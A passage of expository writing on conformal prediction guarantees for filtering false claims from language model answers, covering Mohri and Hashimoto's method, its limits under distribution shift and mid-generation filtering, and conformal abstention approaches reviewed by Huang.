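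The guarantee is also an average over prompts. Suppose 80% of the prompts concern famous people and 20% obscure ones. If filtered answers were fully correct 97.5% of the time for the famous people and 60% for the obscure ones, the average would still be 90%. The lower figure would apply to a reader who asks about the chemist. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With one set of 99 answers, the true rate will typically be between about 87% and 93%.

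The guarantee does not ensure that an answer is useful, since an empty answer contains no false claims. It also covers only agreement with the reference used for marking, including any mistakes in that reference.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, because calibration compensates for bad scores by deleting more claims. Errors that recur across samples can therefore cause many deletions. If ten of the 99 calibration answers each contain a false claim that every sample agrees with, the 90th smallest threshold is the highest possible score, and the system deletes every claim from every new answer.

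Finally, the guarantee holds only if the new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. A system calibrated on famous people has no guarantee for obscure ones. Moon's weaker result on PopQA shows how a threshold can work less well when the subject changes, although that method had no conformal guarantee.

### Guarantees while the model is writing

Mohri and Hashimoto's method works on a finished draft. If a system instead deletes a doubtful sentence halfway through and has the model continue from the shortened text, the later sentences may differ from those in the calibration answers, which the model wrote without interruption. The guarantee then no longer holds for the old threshold. Retrying until a draft retains enough claims after filtering has a similar effect, because the calibration did not select drafts this way.

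Other researchers have applied conformal prediction to individual tokens, to produce a set of candidates that contains the right token with a chosen probability. Mohri and Hashimoto note that such guarantees don't convert into guarantees that a whole text is correct. A set containing 1912, 1915 and 1921 also doesn't determine which year the system should write.

Conformal abstention either gives or withholds a whole answer. Huang describes a system that samples several responses and abstains if their similarity is below a threshold chosen from calibration examples. It can abstain before the reader sees any text. The method controls a stated risk as long as the new questions resemble the calibration questions. A system can always meet a limit on errors per question asked by answering fewer questions, but to meet a limit on errors among answered questions, it must identify which answers are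 wrong.

A model can also weigh abstaining against answering at every token. Contrastive Decoding with Abstention, another method that Huang reviews, runs the model with one prompt that relies on memory, one that includes a document and one that tells it to abstain. It adds the three sets of raw scores, giving more weight to abstaining when the model has little confidence in the other two. Huang warns that these weights neither guarantee that a source is true nor limit the error rate.

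Mohri and Hashimoto's proof still allows a developer to calibrate a filter that acts during writing. It requires only that the strictest setting makes no claims, so a stricter version of an answer need not be a shortened copy of a looser one. A developer could therefore run the complete system, including the filter, on every calibration prompt at each candidate threshold. With 99 prompts and 20 thresholds, this means marking the claims in up to 1,980 answers instead of 99. The resulting threshold would probably also be higher, because the method counts a threshold as safe only if all the stricter ones are safe too, and a stricter filter can send the text in a new direction and cause an error that a looser one would have avoided.
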